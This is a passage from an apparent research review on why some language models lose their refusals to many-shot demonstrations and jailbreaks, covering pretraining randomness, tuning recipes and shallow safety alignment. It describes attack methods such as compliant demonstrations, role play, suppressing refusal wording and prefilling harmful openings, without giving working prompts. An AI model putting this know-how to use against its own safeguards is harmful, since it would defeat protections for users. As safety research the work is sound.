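With more fine-tuning, however, the networks also gave lower probabilities to strings from the other four sources, even after many examples. Training could therefore suppress the relearning too, though larger networks needed more of it. Arora and colleagues suggest that real models have not reached this stage because developers use so little computing power for post-training compared with pretraining. If so, heavier tuning might also weaken in-context learning in real models.

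By contrast, direct preference optimisation (DPO) changed more than the prior, lowering p₁ for all five sources, including the favoured one. In each pair, the preferred string came from the favoured source and the rejected string from one of the other four. p₁ can fall even for the favoured source because DPO rewards only the gap between the two strings, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected string's probability falls further.

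The law also fitted less well with more DPO, as its typical error grew from 5–7% of the average probability with the least training to 10–14% with the most. The fit worsened under SFT too, so the estimates are least reliable for the most heavily tuned models. Still, the contrast between the two methods suggests that models tuned differently may differ in more than their priors.

### Llama before and after tuning

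Arora and colleagues also compared the Base and Instruct versions of a real open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta made the Instruct version by post-training the Base version, so the two have the same size and pretraining. The researchers put as many examples in the prompts as would fit, including compliant answers to HarmBench requests and answers typical of three undesirable personalities.

Instruct had a lower prior probability for all the unsafe behaviours, but as examples accumulated, both versions came to treat the unsafe behaviour as the task. Arora and colleagues concluded that tuning had reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to learn it from examples.

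Their own estimates show that more than the prior changed. On HarmBench, the efficiency κ was 0.035 for Instruct and 0.015 for Base, so each example counted for more in the tuned model. The highest probability that examples could produce, p₁, was 0.39 for Instruct and 0.85 for Base. On the psychopathy questions, both differences were reversed, with κ at 0.064 for Instruct and 0.155 for Base, and p₁ close to 1 for Instruct and about 0.6 for Base.

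These differences are hard to interpret because the speed of learning depends on p₂ as well as on κ and p₁, and different combinations of the three can produce similar curves. The HarmBench test also measured only the probability of one fixed phrase opening a compliant answer. Instruct might have complied just as readily using different words, which would lower p₁ without making the model any safer. The comparison is good evidence that tuning lowered the prior and that examples still worked afterwards, but it does not rule out other changes.

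### Other curves fit as well

The law's parameters are informative only if the law is roughly right. Arora and colleagues fitted four curves to results from seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They expressed each curve's error as a share of the average probability it was supposed to match.

| Curve | Average error |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 16.0% |
| Bayesian | 16.3% |
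| Bounded power law | 16.4% |
| Power law | 16.8% |

The logistic curve is S-shaped. The bounded power law, which Anil and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to their main formula, levels off when there are few examples. Most of the differences in the table were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues claim only that language models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, because curves with no Bayesian basis did equally well.

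The Bayesian law sometimes predicted the rest of a curve from its beginning better than the power law did. In the small networks, given only the first 5% of each curve, its error was 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law. Given the first 10%, the power law did better in the three largest networks.

All four curves fit worst on harmful requests, the case that matters most here. On the personality questions, the Bayesian law's error for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was about 2%. On HarmBench, it was 19% for Llama and 121% for Google's Gemma 2B, so Gemma's typical error was larger than the average probability. The other three curves did no better on Gemma 2B. Much of the close agreement between theory and measurement therefore comes from yes-or-no personality questions, and may not extend to answers that give harmful help.

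### Models do not all share a slope

If models differed only in their priors, they would all learn from examples at the same rate, but the rate may also depend on model size. Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 models of several sizes and found that larger ones often had larger exponents, so they learned faster and needed fewer examples. Bigelow and colleagues similarly found that, among open models, Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more.

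The effect of size seems to depend on the task. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, Anil and colleagues could describe results on two ordinary benchmarks, one of truthful answers and one of school mathematics, with a single exponent for all sizes. Larger models had a lower NLL throughout. The same formula failed on the psychopathy questions, so a shared slope may describe only some behaviours well. Comparing models of equal size removes one source of difference, but those models can still have learned different things in pretraining.

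A difference in priors alone can't easily explain why the success rates of Llama-2 and Qwen cross on AdvBench. Their rates at five and ten demonstrations imply that each additional demonstration changed the log-odds of success about eight times as much for Llama-2 as for Qwen. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over requests of varying difficulty. Qwen may also have been close to a ceiling, with some requests that it would refuse, or fail to answer usefully, after any number of demonstrations, but that would not be a difference in priors either.

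GPT-OSS-20B is even harder to explain by a low starting probability. In Dai and Patel's tests, demonstrations hardly affected it, but they did affect OLMo-3.1-32B, which began only slightly more compliant. The requests that GPT-OSS-20B answered at the start might all be mild ones that it always answers, and its prior for the rest might be far lower. But 128 demonstrations would overcome any prior above about one in 10^55 in the mixture model with Δ = 1. A lower starting probability can therefore explain the flat curve only if each demonstration also affects GPT-OSS-20B much less than it affects the other models, which is a difference in slope.

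## Second explanation: differences come from the base model

If models learn from demonstrations at different speeds, the difference may predate their safety tuning. Pretraining shapes how well a model recognises harmful requests, how useful its answers to them would be and how readily it continues a pattern in its prompt. The same safety examples might therefore produce refusals that are easier to undo in one base model than in another.

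Comparing most pairs of released models cannot show whether the base model causes the difference, because the models differ in both pretraining and tuning. A fair test would apply the same safety tuning to several base models, then measure whether they still differ in how easily examples in a prompt restore refused behaviour.

### Same tuning, different weak points

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this with 150 models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. (They are not the team that tested open models for Cisco.) They started from DataDecide, a public collection of small base models. It includes models with one billion weights pretrained on 25 mixtures of text, or data recipes, with three pretraining runs for each recipe. The three runs differ only in their random seed, a number that sets the model's initial weights and the order of the training text.

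Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training, SFT followed by DPO, with the safety examples in the SFT stage. They did this twice for each base model, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a refusal. It answered every prompt 20 times, and an automatic judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. This gave a non-refusal rate for each model on each prompt.

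Correlating two models' lists of rates shows whether the same prompts get past both. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together, even if one model complies far more often overall, and near 0 if one list is no guide to the other. With only 20 responses per prompt, luck would keep even two identical models below 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the raw correlation *r* by the reliability of the two models' rates:

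corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b)

They estimated each reliability, ρ, by comparing a model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones. For a typical pair of models from one pretraining run, the correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985.

| What the two models share | Correlation, all jailbreak prompts | Correlation, template and request effects removed | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
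|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but not the same run | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

Reordering the tuning examples hardly changed which prompts worked. Repeating the pretraining on the same text changed it considerably, and switching to different text changed it only a little more. These three changes ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. Repeating the pretraining also had a larger effect than reordering the tuning examples in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and in 1,200 responses that two of the researchers labelled by hand.

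Much of the 0.811 correlation reflects what nearly all models have in common. Some jailbreak templates work on almost any model, and some requests are easy to refuse. Chang and colleagues used a subset of 1,212 prompts, which combined 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, to estimate the effect of each template and each request on a model, then subtracted both. This left the model's reaction to particular combinations, which correlated at only 0.421 between two runs on the same data. The last column of the table counts a jailbreak as reliable if it gets past a model at least nine times in ten.

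The pattern was distinctive enough to identify a model's origin. Given one tuned model's rates, the researchers could pick out the other model from the same pretraining run in all 75 cases. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time.

### Chance in pretraining

The random seed explains little of this. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and the same text in the same order. The two reruns differed only through tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out parallel arithmetic. In a short test of such runs, the weights already differed after the first training step. After full pretraining and tuning, models from the two reruns correlated at 0.851, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run. Therefore, even with a complete list of a model's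 training data, one could not tell which jailbreaks work on it.

Such differences can exist even when overall results are similar. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of base models with 14 million to 410 million weights and found highly consistent training dynamics apart from a few outliers. None of those models had learned to refuse, but the result makes it less likely that the runs in DataDecide differ on jailbreaks because some of them went wrong.

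Chance also affects the results of fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) offers a comparison from outside safety. It measured human-like reasoning biases in models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three different seeds. Bias scores varied moderately between seeds, and a few biases nearly vanished under one seed but not another. Averaging over the seeds revealed a stable pattern. Chang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that these biases depend more on the base model than on the instruction data.

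In one experiment, Chang and colleagues measured the strength of a model's activity along a direction associated with refusal, midway through its computation. For each prompt, they replaced this single number with the corresponding one from a model from another run. This moved the edited model's pattern of refusals about halfway towards the similarity expected between two models from the same run. The experiment covered only one data recipe, but the result fits the idea that the same tuning teaches different base models to refuse somewhat different prompts.

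### How often a model complies

Which prompts get past a model is a separate matter from how many do. For the second, Chang and colleagues averaged each model's non-refusal rates over all the jailbreak prompts, which gives an attack success rate, and divided the variance between models among three sources:

- **Data recipe:** 49% (95% interval 12–70%)
- **Pretraining run:** 32% (16–59%)
- **Order of the tuning examples:** 19% (11–37%)

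Pretraining data seems to matter much more here than it did for the choice of prompts, but the intervals are too wide to be sure. The split of variance between the pretraining run and the data recipe also depends on the judge. With a second automatic judge, the pretraining run accounted for 49% of the variance and the data recipe for 23%.

All three effects were modest in absolute terms, with standard deviations of 3.5 percentage points between data recipes, 2.7 between runs on the same data and 2.1 between orderings of the tuning examples. But differences of this size are enough to mislead a small study. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the order given by the six-model averages.

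Changing the safety data had a larger effect than changing the pretraining recipe. Chang and colleagues took three of the base models and replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the SFT stage with the same number from other public collections. They kept the number of refusals of harmful requests the same and did not change the DPO stage. The average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%, although they had predicted a rise. The averages for the 25 pretraining recipes spanned 20 points, from 46% to 66%. On two related recipes, the new safety data lowered the rate from 52% to 36% and 38%.

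These rates are too high because the judge missed many refusals. A correction based on human labels lowered the average for the 150 models from 53% to 28%. A small human check found no clear sign that the judge treated the models with the new safety data differently, so its errors probably do not explain those models' lower rates.

The new safety data also changed which prompts worked. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at 0.558, well below the 0.811 for different runs with the same safety data. Almost all of this drop came from prompts in WildJailbreak, which had also supplied training examples for the original safety data. On HarmBench jailbreaks, the correlation between models with different safety data was 0.821, slightly higher than the 0.773 for different runs with the same safety data. The base model's influence therefore seems to persist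 on some kinds of prompt when the safety data changes, but the safety data seems to largely override it on the kinds it covered directly.

### A check on larger models

A comparison in *Refuse without Refusal* also suggests that the base model matters, this time in models closer in size to those people use. The paper fine-tuned four base models with seven to nine billion parameters in the same way, using safety examples that contained both a refusal and a reason. It also tested the developers' own tuned versions. The table shows how many AdvBench requests each model answered.

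| Model family | Same tuning for all | Developer's own tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 13% |

With the same tuning, the four models were almost indistinguishable on plain requests, so most of the 66-point spread between the released versions must come from what the developers did after pretraining. But plain requests are an easy test. On four harder benchmarks, most of which include jailbreaks, the identically tuned models complied with 14% to 21% of requests on average, so some difference between base models remained.

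The effect of a change in the safety data also depended on the base model. When the safety examples contained refusals without reasons, Mistral's average on the harder benchmarks was 27% instead of 16%, while Qwen's was 15% instead of 16%. Mistral's 11-point difference is large compared with the 2.1-point standard deviation from reordering the tuning examples in Chang's smaller models. The base model and safety data can therefore interact, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes to the differences between models.

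### What a model learns late in pretraining

Developers can also include safety material in pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The safety material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. They introduced it at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all. The models that never received it were trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. All the models then received the same post-training, which included refusal examples.

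With ordinary sampling, models first trained on the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were generally the safest after post-training. Before post-training, models trained only on filtered text were the least safe, perhaps because they had learned too little about harmful content to avoid it. An earlier start made it easier to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's internal activity, but the earliest start did not produce the safest models, so the ability to recognise harm evidently does not guarantee refusal. The start time also determined how much safety material a model was trained on, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of timing and quantity.

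Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varied only the data used in the last part of pretraining. They made six copies of a partly trained model with one billion weights and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount already used to train it. One copy got general web text, for example, and another got safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six then had the same SFT, which taught them to refuse, and the same DPO.

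After SFT, the two copies refused harmful requests at similar rates, 89.5% for the web copy and 88.2% for the safety copy. The DPO stage rewarded generally helpful answers and had no safety goal, but as a side effect it lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. When Lu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to teach both copies to find greatest common divisors, the copies learned the task equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

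The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 34.8 points during DPO for the copy that saw the safety text last, and by 50.7 points for the copy that saw it first. DPO changed the weights of the web and safety copies by almost the same amount, so the size of the change does not explain why the safety copy kept its refusals.

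However, the safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found little difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. The protection shrank from 9.1 points to 0.5 when the same 500 million tokens followed about four trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion. A final 500 million tokens would probably make no difference to a fully pretrained model, although a proportionally larger amount might. More broadly, two models can pass the same safety tests after SFT and still differ in how easily their refusals can be weakened.

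### From jailbreaks to demonstrations

None of these experiments tested whether demonstrations weaken refusals, and demonstrations, unlike DPO and reinforcement learning, don't change a model's weights. The jailbreaks that Chang and colleagues used are mostly not sets of demonstrations, and their models could take in only 2,048 tokens, too few for a long series. Their models were also very small, which matters because larger models often learn faster from examples. Llama-2 resisted other attacks much better than it resisted demonstrations, so a model that resists other attacks may still be vulnerable to demonstrations.

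The one piece of direct evidence about demonstrations concerns refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* also tested base models without fine-tuning, using a prompt with written safety instructions, three example refusals and two ordinary answers. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B complied with only 0% to 4% of AdvBench requests. The paper leaves out Qwen2.5-7B because it often ended its output prematurely. Base models can therefore pick up refusal from a prompt before any safety tuning, though at least one handled the same prompt very differently from the rest. It is not yet known whether base models also differ in how quickly they pick up compliance. Testing this would require giving several base models identical safety tuning and measuring each one's slope.

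### Explaining a gap between two released models

If two released models of the same size differ by five points in attack success rate and only one developer used DPO, it would be premature to credit DPO, because the difference could be due to chance. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a single model typically lay 3.4 points from the average for its data recipe. The difference between two models with the same data and tuning would therefore have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points (3.44 × √2). If larger models vary by a similar amount, the gaps of 4 to 9 points between Llama-2 and Qwen on HarmBench are weak evidence of how either was tuned. The 24-point gap between Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 is too large to be explained by this kind of chance, but it could still come from different pretraining data, different tuning or both.

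A model's weakness to one kind of attack is even less certain evidence about its tuning. The most successful of the 91 jailbreak templates on one model remained the most successful in 67% of cases when only the order of the tuning examples changed, but in 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data. Even when one template led another by more than 20 points, the lead reversed in 8.9% of comparisons between runs. Llama-2's unusual weakness to demonstrations could therefore be partly due to chance in its pretraining run. Checking this would require pretraining it again, and Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each run of a model with seven billion weights took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

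A cheaper way to isolate safety tuning is to compare released models built on the same base model, as Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat are.

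## Third explanation: the data and method of safety tuning

A developer chooses which answers a model learns to imitate, which answers earn a reward and which attacks the training covers. These choices, the model's tuning recipe, could explain why some models stop refusing after fewer demonstrations than others. Vicuna and Llama-2-chat offer a natural test because Vicuna 1.5, the version that Wei and colleagues tested, was also tuned from Llama 2. LMSYS, which built Vicuna, gives this starting point in its *Vicuna Model Card*, and the model notes in the benchmark paper *HarmBench* (2024) confirm it.

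Vicuna's model card doesn't specify whether "Llama 2" means the base model or Meta's chat model. It refers readers to an appendix of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which describes fine-tuning a base model but covers earlier versions of Vicuna, built on the first Llama. LMSYS probably kept the same procedure for Llama 2. If so, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat come from the same pretraining run, so neither pretraining data nor chance in pretraining can explain the gap between them.

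### How the developers tuned four models

Meta describes its safety-tuning method in *Llama 2* (2023), and Alibaba describes its own in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) covers the first version of Mistral's model. The table compares these accounts with LMSYS's. Red-teaming means having people try to provoke harmful answers so the developer can fix the weaknesses they find.

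| Model | Tuning data | Safety data | Preference training | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | About 125,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users | None described | None described | None described |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 27,540 written examples and over a million compared pairs of answers | A few thousand written examples, then safety comparisons | Yes, with a separate reward model for safety | Over 350 people |
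| Qwen-7B-chat | Conversations annotated for the purpose | Yes, amount not given | Yes for the model family, unclear for this model | None described |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, first version | Public instruction datasets | None described | None described | None described |

Vicuna learned by imitating ChatGPT's side of conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. It had no safety-tuning stage, so its refusals probably come from conversations in which ChatGPT declined a request. The developers filtered out some inappropriate conversations, which may have removed some of those refusals.

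Llama-2-chat had by far the most elaborate safety tuning of the four. Annotators first wrote adversarial requests together with safe answers for the model to imitate. After a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote requests meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and chose the safer of two answers, and Meta used these choices to train a reward model that scored the safety of new answers. The 7B model also learned by imitation at this stage, because Meta fine-tuned its smaller models on the highest-reward answers sampled from its 70B model.

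Meta then used safety context distillation. The developers put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of an adversarial request, let the model answer, and then fine-tuned it to give the same answer without the instruction. This sometimes made good answers vaguer, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

Over several months, the red-teamers tried both single requests and extended dialogues, and Meta added what they found to the training data. The number of prompts that drew a violating answer from the 7B model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

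Alibaba's annotators wrote safety data about violence, bias and pornography. The *Qwen Technical Report* also describes a reward model and reinforcement learning. Its human evaluation included the 14B model with and without reinforcement learning, but only a supervised version of the 7B. The released Qwen-7B-chat may therefore have had no preference training.

Jiang and colleagues present their chat model as a simple demonstration that the base model is easy to fine-tune. For safety, they recommend an optional system message. The model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test with this message, but they do not report the refusal rate without it, so the message's effect is hard to judge. Wei and colleagues tested the second version of the model, which Jiang and colleagues' paper does not cover.

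### One base model, two recipes

With ten demonstrations each, the attack success rate was lower for Llama-2 than for Vicuna, by 29 percentage points on AdvBench and 10 on HarmBench. If the two models share a base model, the difference must come from tuning or test conditions.

Meta's safety message and the use of Vicuna's own answers as demonstrations may both have favoured Llama-2, so the data and method of safety tuning may explain only part of the gap.

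The log-odds of success on AdvBench rose by 2.1 for Vicuna and 2.3 for Llama-2 between five and ten demonstrations, far more than for Qwen, which has a different base model. This is consistent with Meta's tuning having lowered the starting probability but left the slope, inherited from the base model, almost unchanged. The evidence is thin, with only two measurements per model. The pattern disappears on HarmBench because Vicuna's rate had already levelled off at five demonstrations, while Llama-2's was still rising.

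Llama-2-chat and Vicuna differ in the source of their training examples, the amount of safety data, and the use of preference data, context distillation and red-teaming. Because all of these differ at once, even a perfectly fair test of the two models could not identify which of them mattered.

### What each kind of training teaches

A model trained to imitate chat logs learns to refuse only to the extent that the logs contain refusals. If users mostly share conversations in which ChatGPT was helpful, the model trains on many compliant answers and few refusals. Imitation also doesn't directly penalise harmful answers. Their probability falls only because probabilities must sum to one, so making a refusal more likely makes other answers less likely overall.

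A preference pair can penalise a harmful answer only if it contains one. In Meta's safety comparisons, the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of cases. Both answers were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. A pair of unsafe answers can train the reward model to prefer the less bad one, but it contains no example of a refusal.

Training on adversarial requests can stop a model from relying on superficial signs of harm. A model that has seen only blunt requests may fail to recognise the same request inside a story. Meta asked its annotators to vary the style as well as the topic, using styles such as role play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English. The published list does not include long series of compliant examples, though it is not exhaustive. If such prompts were rare in the training data, that would help explain why Llama-2 resisted rewording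 so much better than it resisted demonstrations.

The models also differ in the length of their training sequences. During supervised fine-tuning, Meta packed unrelated requests and answers together to fill sequences of 4,096 tokens. If the model could attend across the boundaries between them, its context sometimes contained several helpful answers followed by a refusal, which may have trained it to respond to each request independently of the earlier ones. Alibaba limited its sequences to 2,048 tokens, which is shorter than many prompts in the demonstration tests. No experiment on these models has isolated the effect of sequence length, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

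### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model can also learn to refuse without learning much about the harmful answer it is supposed to avoid. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that Llama-2-7B-chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety tuning, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that an apology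 rarely precedes detailed help, so a developer can get nearly all the visible benefit of safety tuning by making the model likely to begin with an apology.

The tuned models appear to use this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of each tuned model with those of its base model at each token of harmful answers. The difference was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Llama-2-7B-chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty.

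This matters for demonstrations because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(opening | prompt) × P(rest | opening, prompt)

Suppose tuning cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. The NLL of the whole answer rises by ln 500, or 6.2, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 500. Demonstrations then only have to make the opening likely again, after which the model continues as the base model would. This would look like a lower prior with the same slope, much as Anil and colleagues found when they measured the effect of demonstrations during training. The connection is an inference, because supplying an opening differs from showing earlier examples and letting the model generate its own opening.

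Qi and colleagues suggest why SFT and reinforcement learning both produce shallow refusals. People who write examples for SFT would not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces harmful text to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical account that covers SFT and DPO alike. A language model tends to continue an answer in the direction it has already taken. After "I'm sorry, but I", the base model already expects most of what follows, so there is little left to learn from the later words of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues assume that the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. They prove that, at the start of training, the gradient of the next-token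 probabilities at those positions is smaller than

C · √(2ε)

The gradient measures how much a small change in the weights would change the probabilities, and C is an upper limit on how strongly the weights affect the model's raw token scores. The gradient is at most 0.2C when ε is 0.02 and at most 0.02C when ε is 0.0002, so training acts mainly on the opening.

Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. On 256 harmful requests, the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but settled around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the limit is C itself, which rules out very little. The theorem describes a tendency that probably exists in real models, but does not show how strong it is.

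If this account is right, switching from imitation to preference pairs will not by itself make refusals deeper. The content and order of the training examples may matter more.

### Training deeper refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with both a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse from the start. The rest of the time, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch to the refusal. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own original answers.

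The success rate with five supplied tokens dropped from 42.1% to 2.8%. An automated search for text that defeats refusals succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%, and varying the random sampling settings succeeded on 11.3% of the 330 harmful requests, down from 54.9%. The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. A few hundred examples of the right kind can therefore make a large difference to a model that had already gone through Meta's entire recipe. These attacks all work on how the final answer begins or continues, and none uses a series of demonstrations, so the result does not show that deeper refusals hold up against examples.

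Later work has deepened refusals in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented DPO data in planned stages and compared the result with ordinary DPO on three models. Over the first 128 tokens, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as much. Between tokens 20 and 100, where shallow training usually has little effect, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Two models trained with DPO can therefore differ in how deep their refusals are.

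*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and commit to a decision before it replies. This spreads the effect of training over the assessment, with a peak near the decision, instead of concentrating it in the first words. Overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, so safety continues to depend a good deal on one point in the output. The paper also found that training had made the reply itself more resistant, not just the decision.

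A model whose refusals are shallow may still recognise harm later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of answers and examined the model's internal activity at that marker. The activity distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answers grew longer, while the answer's own tokens carried a much weaker signal. Some tuning recipes may therefore fail to connect recognition of harm with refusal, even though the model has what it needs to make that connection.

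### Changing the recipe for the same model

Comparing a model before and after additional tuning avoids the problem of different base models. In the earlier experiment, replacing only the safety data roughly halved the rate at which small models answered jailbreak prompts. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench to test whether newer models resist attacks better simply because their training data included the benchmark.

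After fine-tuning, the average success rate across 13 attacks fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on a new set of requests chosen to have little overlap with it. The similar drops suggest that the models learned something more general than the benchmark's requests. The fine-tuned models still had an average rate of 32.1% on HarmBench, compared with 19.8% for two leading closed models, so exposure to the benchmark probably explains only part of the newer models' advantage.

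The published figures probably contain an error, because the results for fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench are identical, for all 13 attacks, to those for fine-tuned Qwen on the new requests. Without those two columns, the average drop is about 20 points for Qwen on HarmBench and 18 points for Mistral on the new requests, so the direction of the result does not change. Xu and colleagues do not describe the answers they trained the models to give, so readers cannot tell what kind of safety data produced the improvement.

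The benefit varied between attacks. On the new requests, Mistral's rate fell from 62% to 10% under an attack that varies ready-made prompts, but only from 94% to 92% under an attack that optimises each prompt. None of the 13 attacks was a plain series of demonstrations. Because the results differed so much between attacks, the average is a poor guide to how the same tuning would affect an attack that Xu and colleagues did not test.

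Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared DPO with three forms of activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged. They used Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all already tuned by their developers, and gave each method the same number of examples from the same safety dataset. The table shows average success rates for two attacks, before and after fine-tuning the models on harmless instructions. One attack relies on role play and the other tells the model to avoid the usual wording of a refusal. Flow-based steering was the most effective steering method of the three.

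| Method | Role play, before | Role play, after | Refusal wording, before | Refusal wording, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 41.1% | 73.5% | 28.8% | 39.4% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 1.7% | 14.9% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 19.8% | 35.8% |

An extra round of DPO almost eliminated successful attacks on models that had been fairly easy to attack. Tuning alone can therefore change the attack success rate by nearly 40 points on the same base model. But much of the protection disappeared after harmless fine-tuning, so a low success rate after DPO does not guarantee that the refusals will last. The DPO models also refused 27.7% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 20.5%.

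In tests on the smallest model, Guan and colleagues found that DPO worked better with more preference pairs, and with pairs filtered for a clear contrast between the safe and unsafe answers. Fewer than one in five pairs in Meta's safety data for Llama 2 had such a contrast, so much of that data was far from ideal by that standard. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Meta used the pairs to train a reward model instead of applying DPO.

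The experiment did not test SFT, so it does not show that DPO is better. Neither attack relied on demonstrations. DPO changed more than the prior in the toy networks described earlier, which is a reason to expect that the choice of method could also matter for attacks that use demonstrations, but strings from artificial sources are very different from harmful requests.

### What the published recipes leave out

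Later developers have published longer accounts, but these don't always include the details needed to explain a gap between models. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists safety as one of seven skills covered by more than 500,000 supervised fine-tuning examples, but gives only the total for all seven. Alibaba then ran two rounds of preference training. In the first, it applied DPO to a fixed set of pairs. In the second, the model generated several answers to each request, and a reward model picked the best and the worst to form a new pair.

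The second round could help against shallow refusals if the model sometimes produces harmful answers, because DPO can then make those answers less likely. If the model nearly always refuses, both answers in the pair will be refusals and the harmful text will again go unpenalised. Which of these happened depends on the requests Alibaba used and how often the model complied with them. Alibaba may also have used a different recipe for Qwen2.5, which was less vulnerable to demonstrations than Llama-3.1.

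Xu and colleagues attribute the best recent models' resistance to attacks to better data curation, several stages of alignment and extensive red-teaming. This is plausible, but they did not vary any of those factors separately. They also found that attacks on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, two recent open models, succeeded about 62% of the time on average, so newer models do not necessarily have better safety tuning.

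Missing details about safety tuning limit what anyone can conclude about the models in the demonstration tests. Qwen's slower rise between five and ten demonstrations could reflect its safety data, but Alibaba did not disclose how much it used. Mistral's high success rate fits the apparent lack of safety tuning in its first version, but Wei and colleagues tested the second. Outside researchers cannot rebuild even Llama-2-chat, the best documented of the four. Qi and colleagues wanted to add their deeper refusals to its original tuning, but Meta had not released the pipeline, so they fine-tuned the finished model instead. For the same reason, outside researchers cannot test whether ten demonstrations would work more often if Meta's tuning had left out the red-teaming or the context distillation.

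## Fourth explanation: models treat the examples differently

Two models with the same starting probability and similar safety data could still react differently to a demonstration if they treat it as different kinds of text. Suppose a prompt contains twenty customer complaints, each followed by a rude reply, and then a new complaint. A model that treats the replies as its own earlier answers will probably write another rude one. A model that treats them as instructions may do the same, because they show what the user wants. But if a model treats them as quoted material, they show only how somebody else answered, and a polite reply remains more likely.

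If this explanation is correct, open models that resist the examples may do so because earlier answers in the prompt have less influence on what they write next, rather than because they learned stronger refusals.

### How a model tells who is speaking

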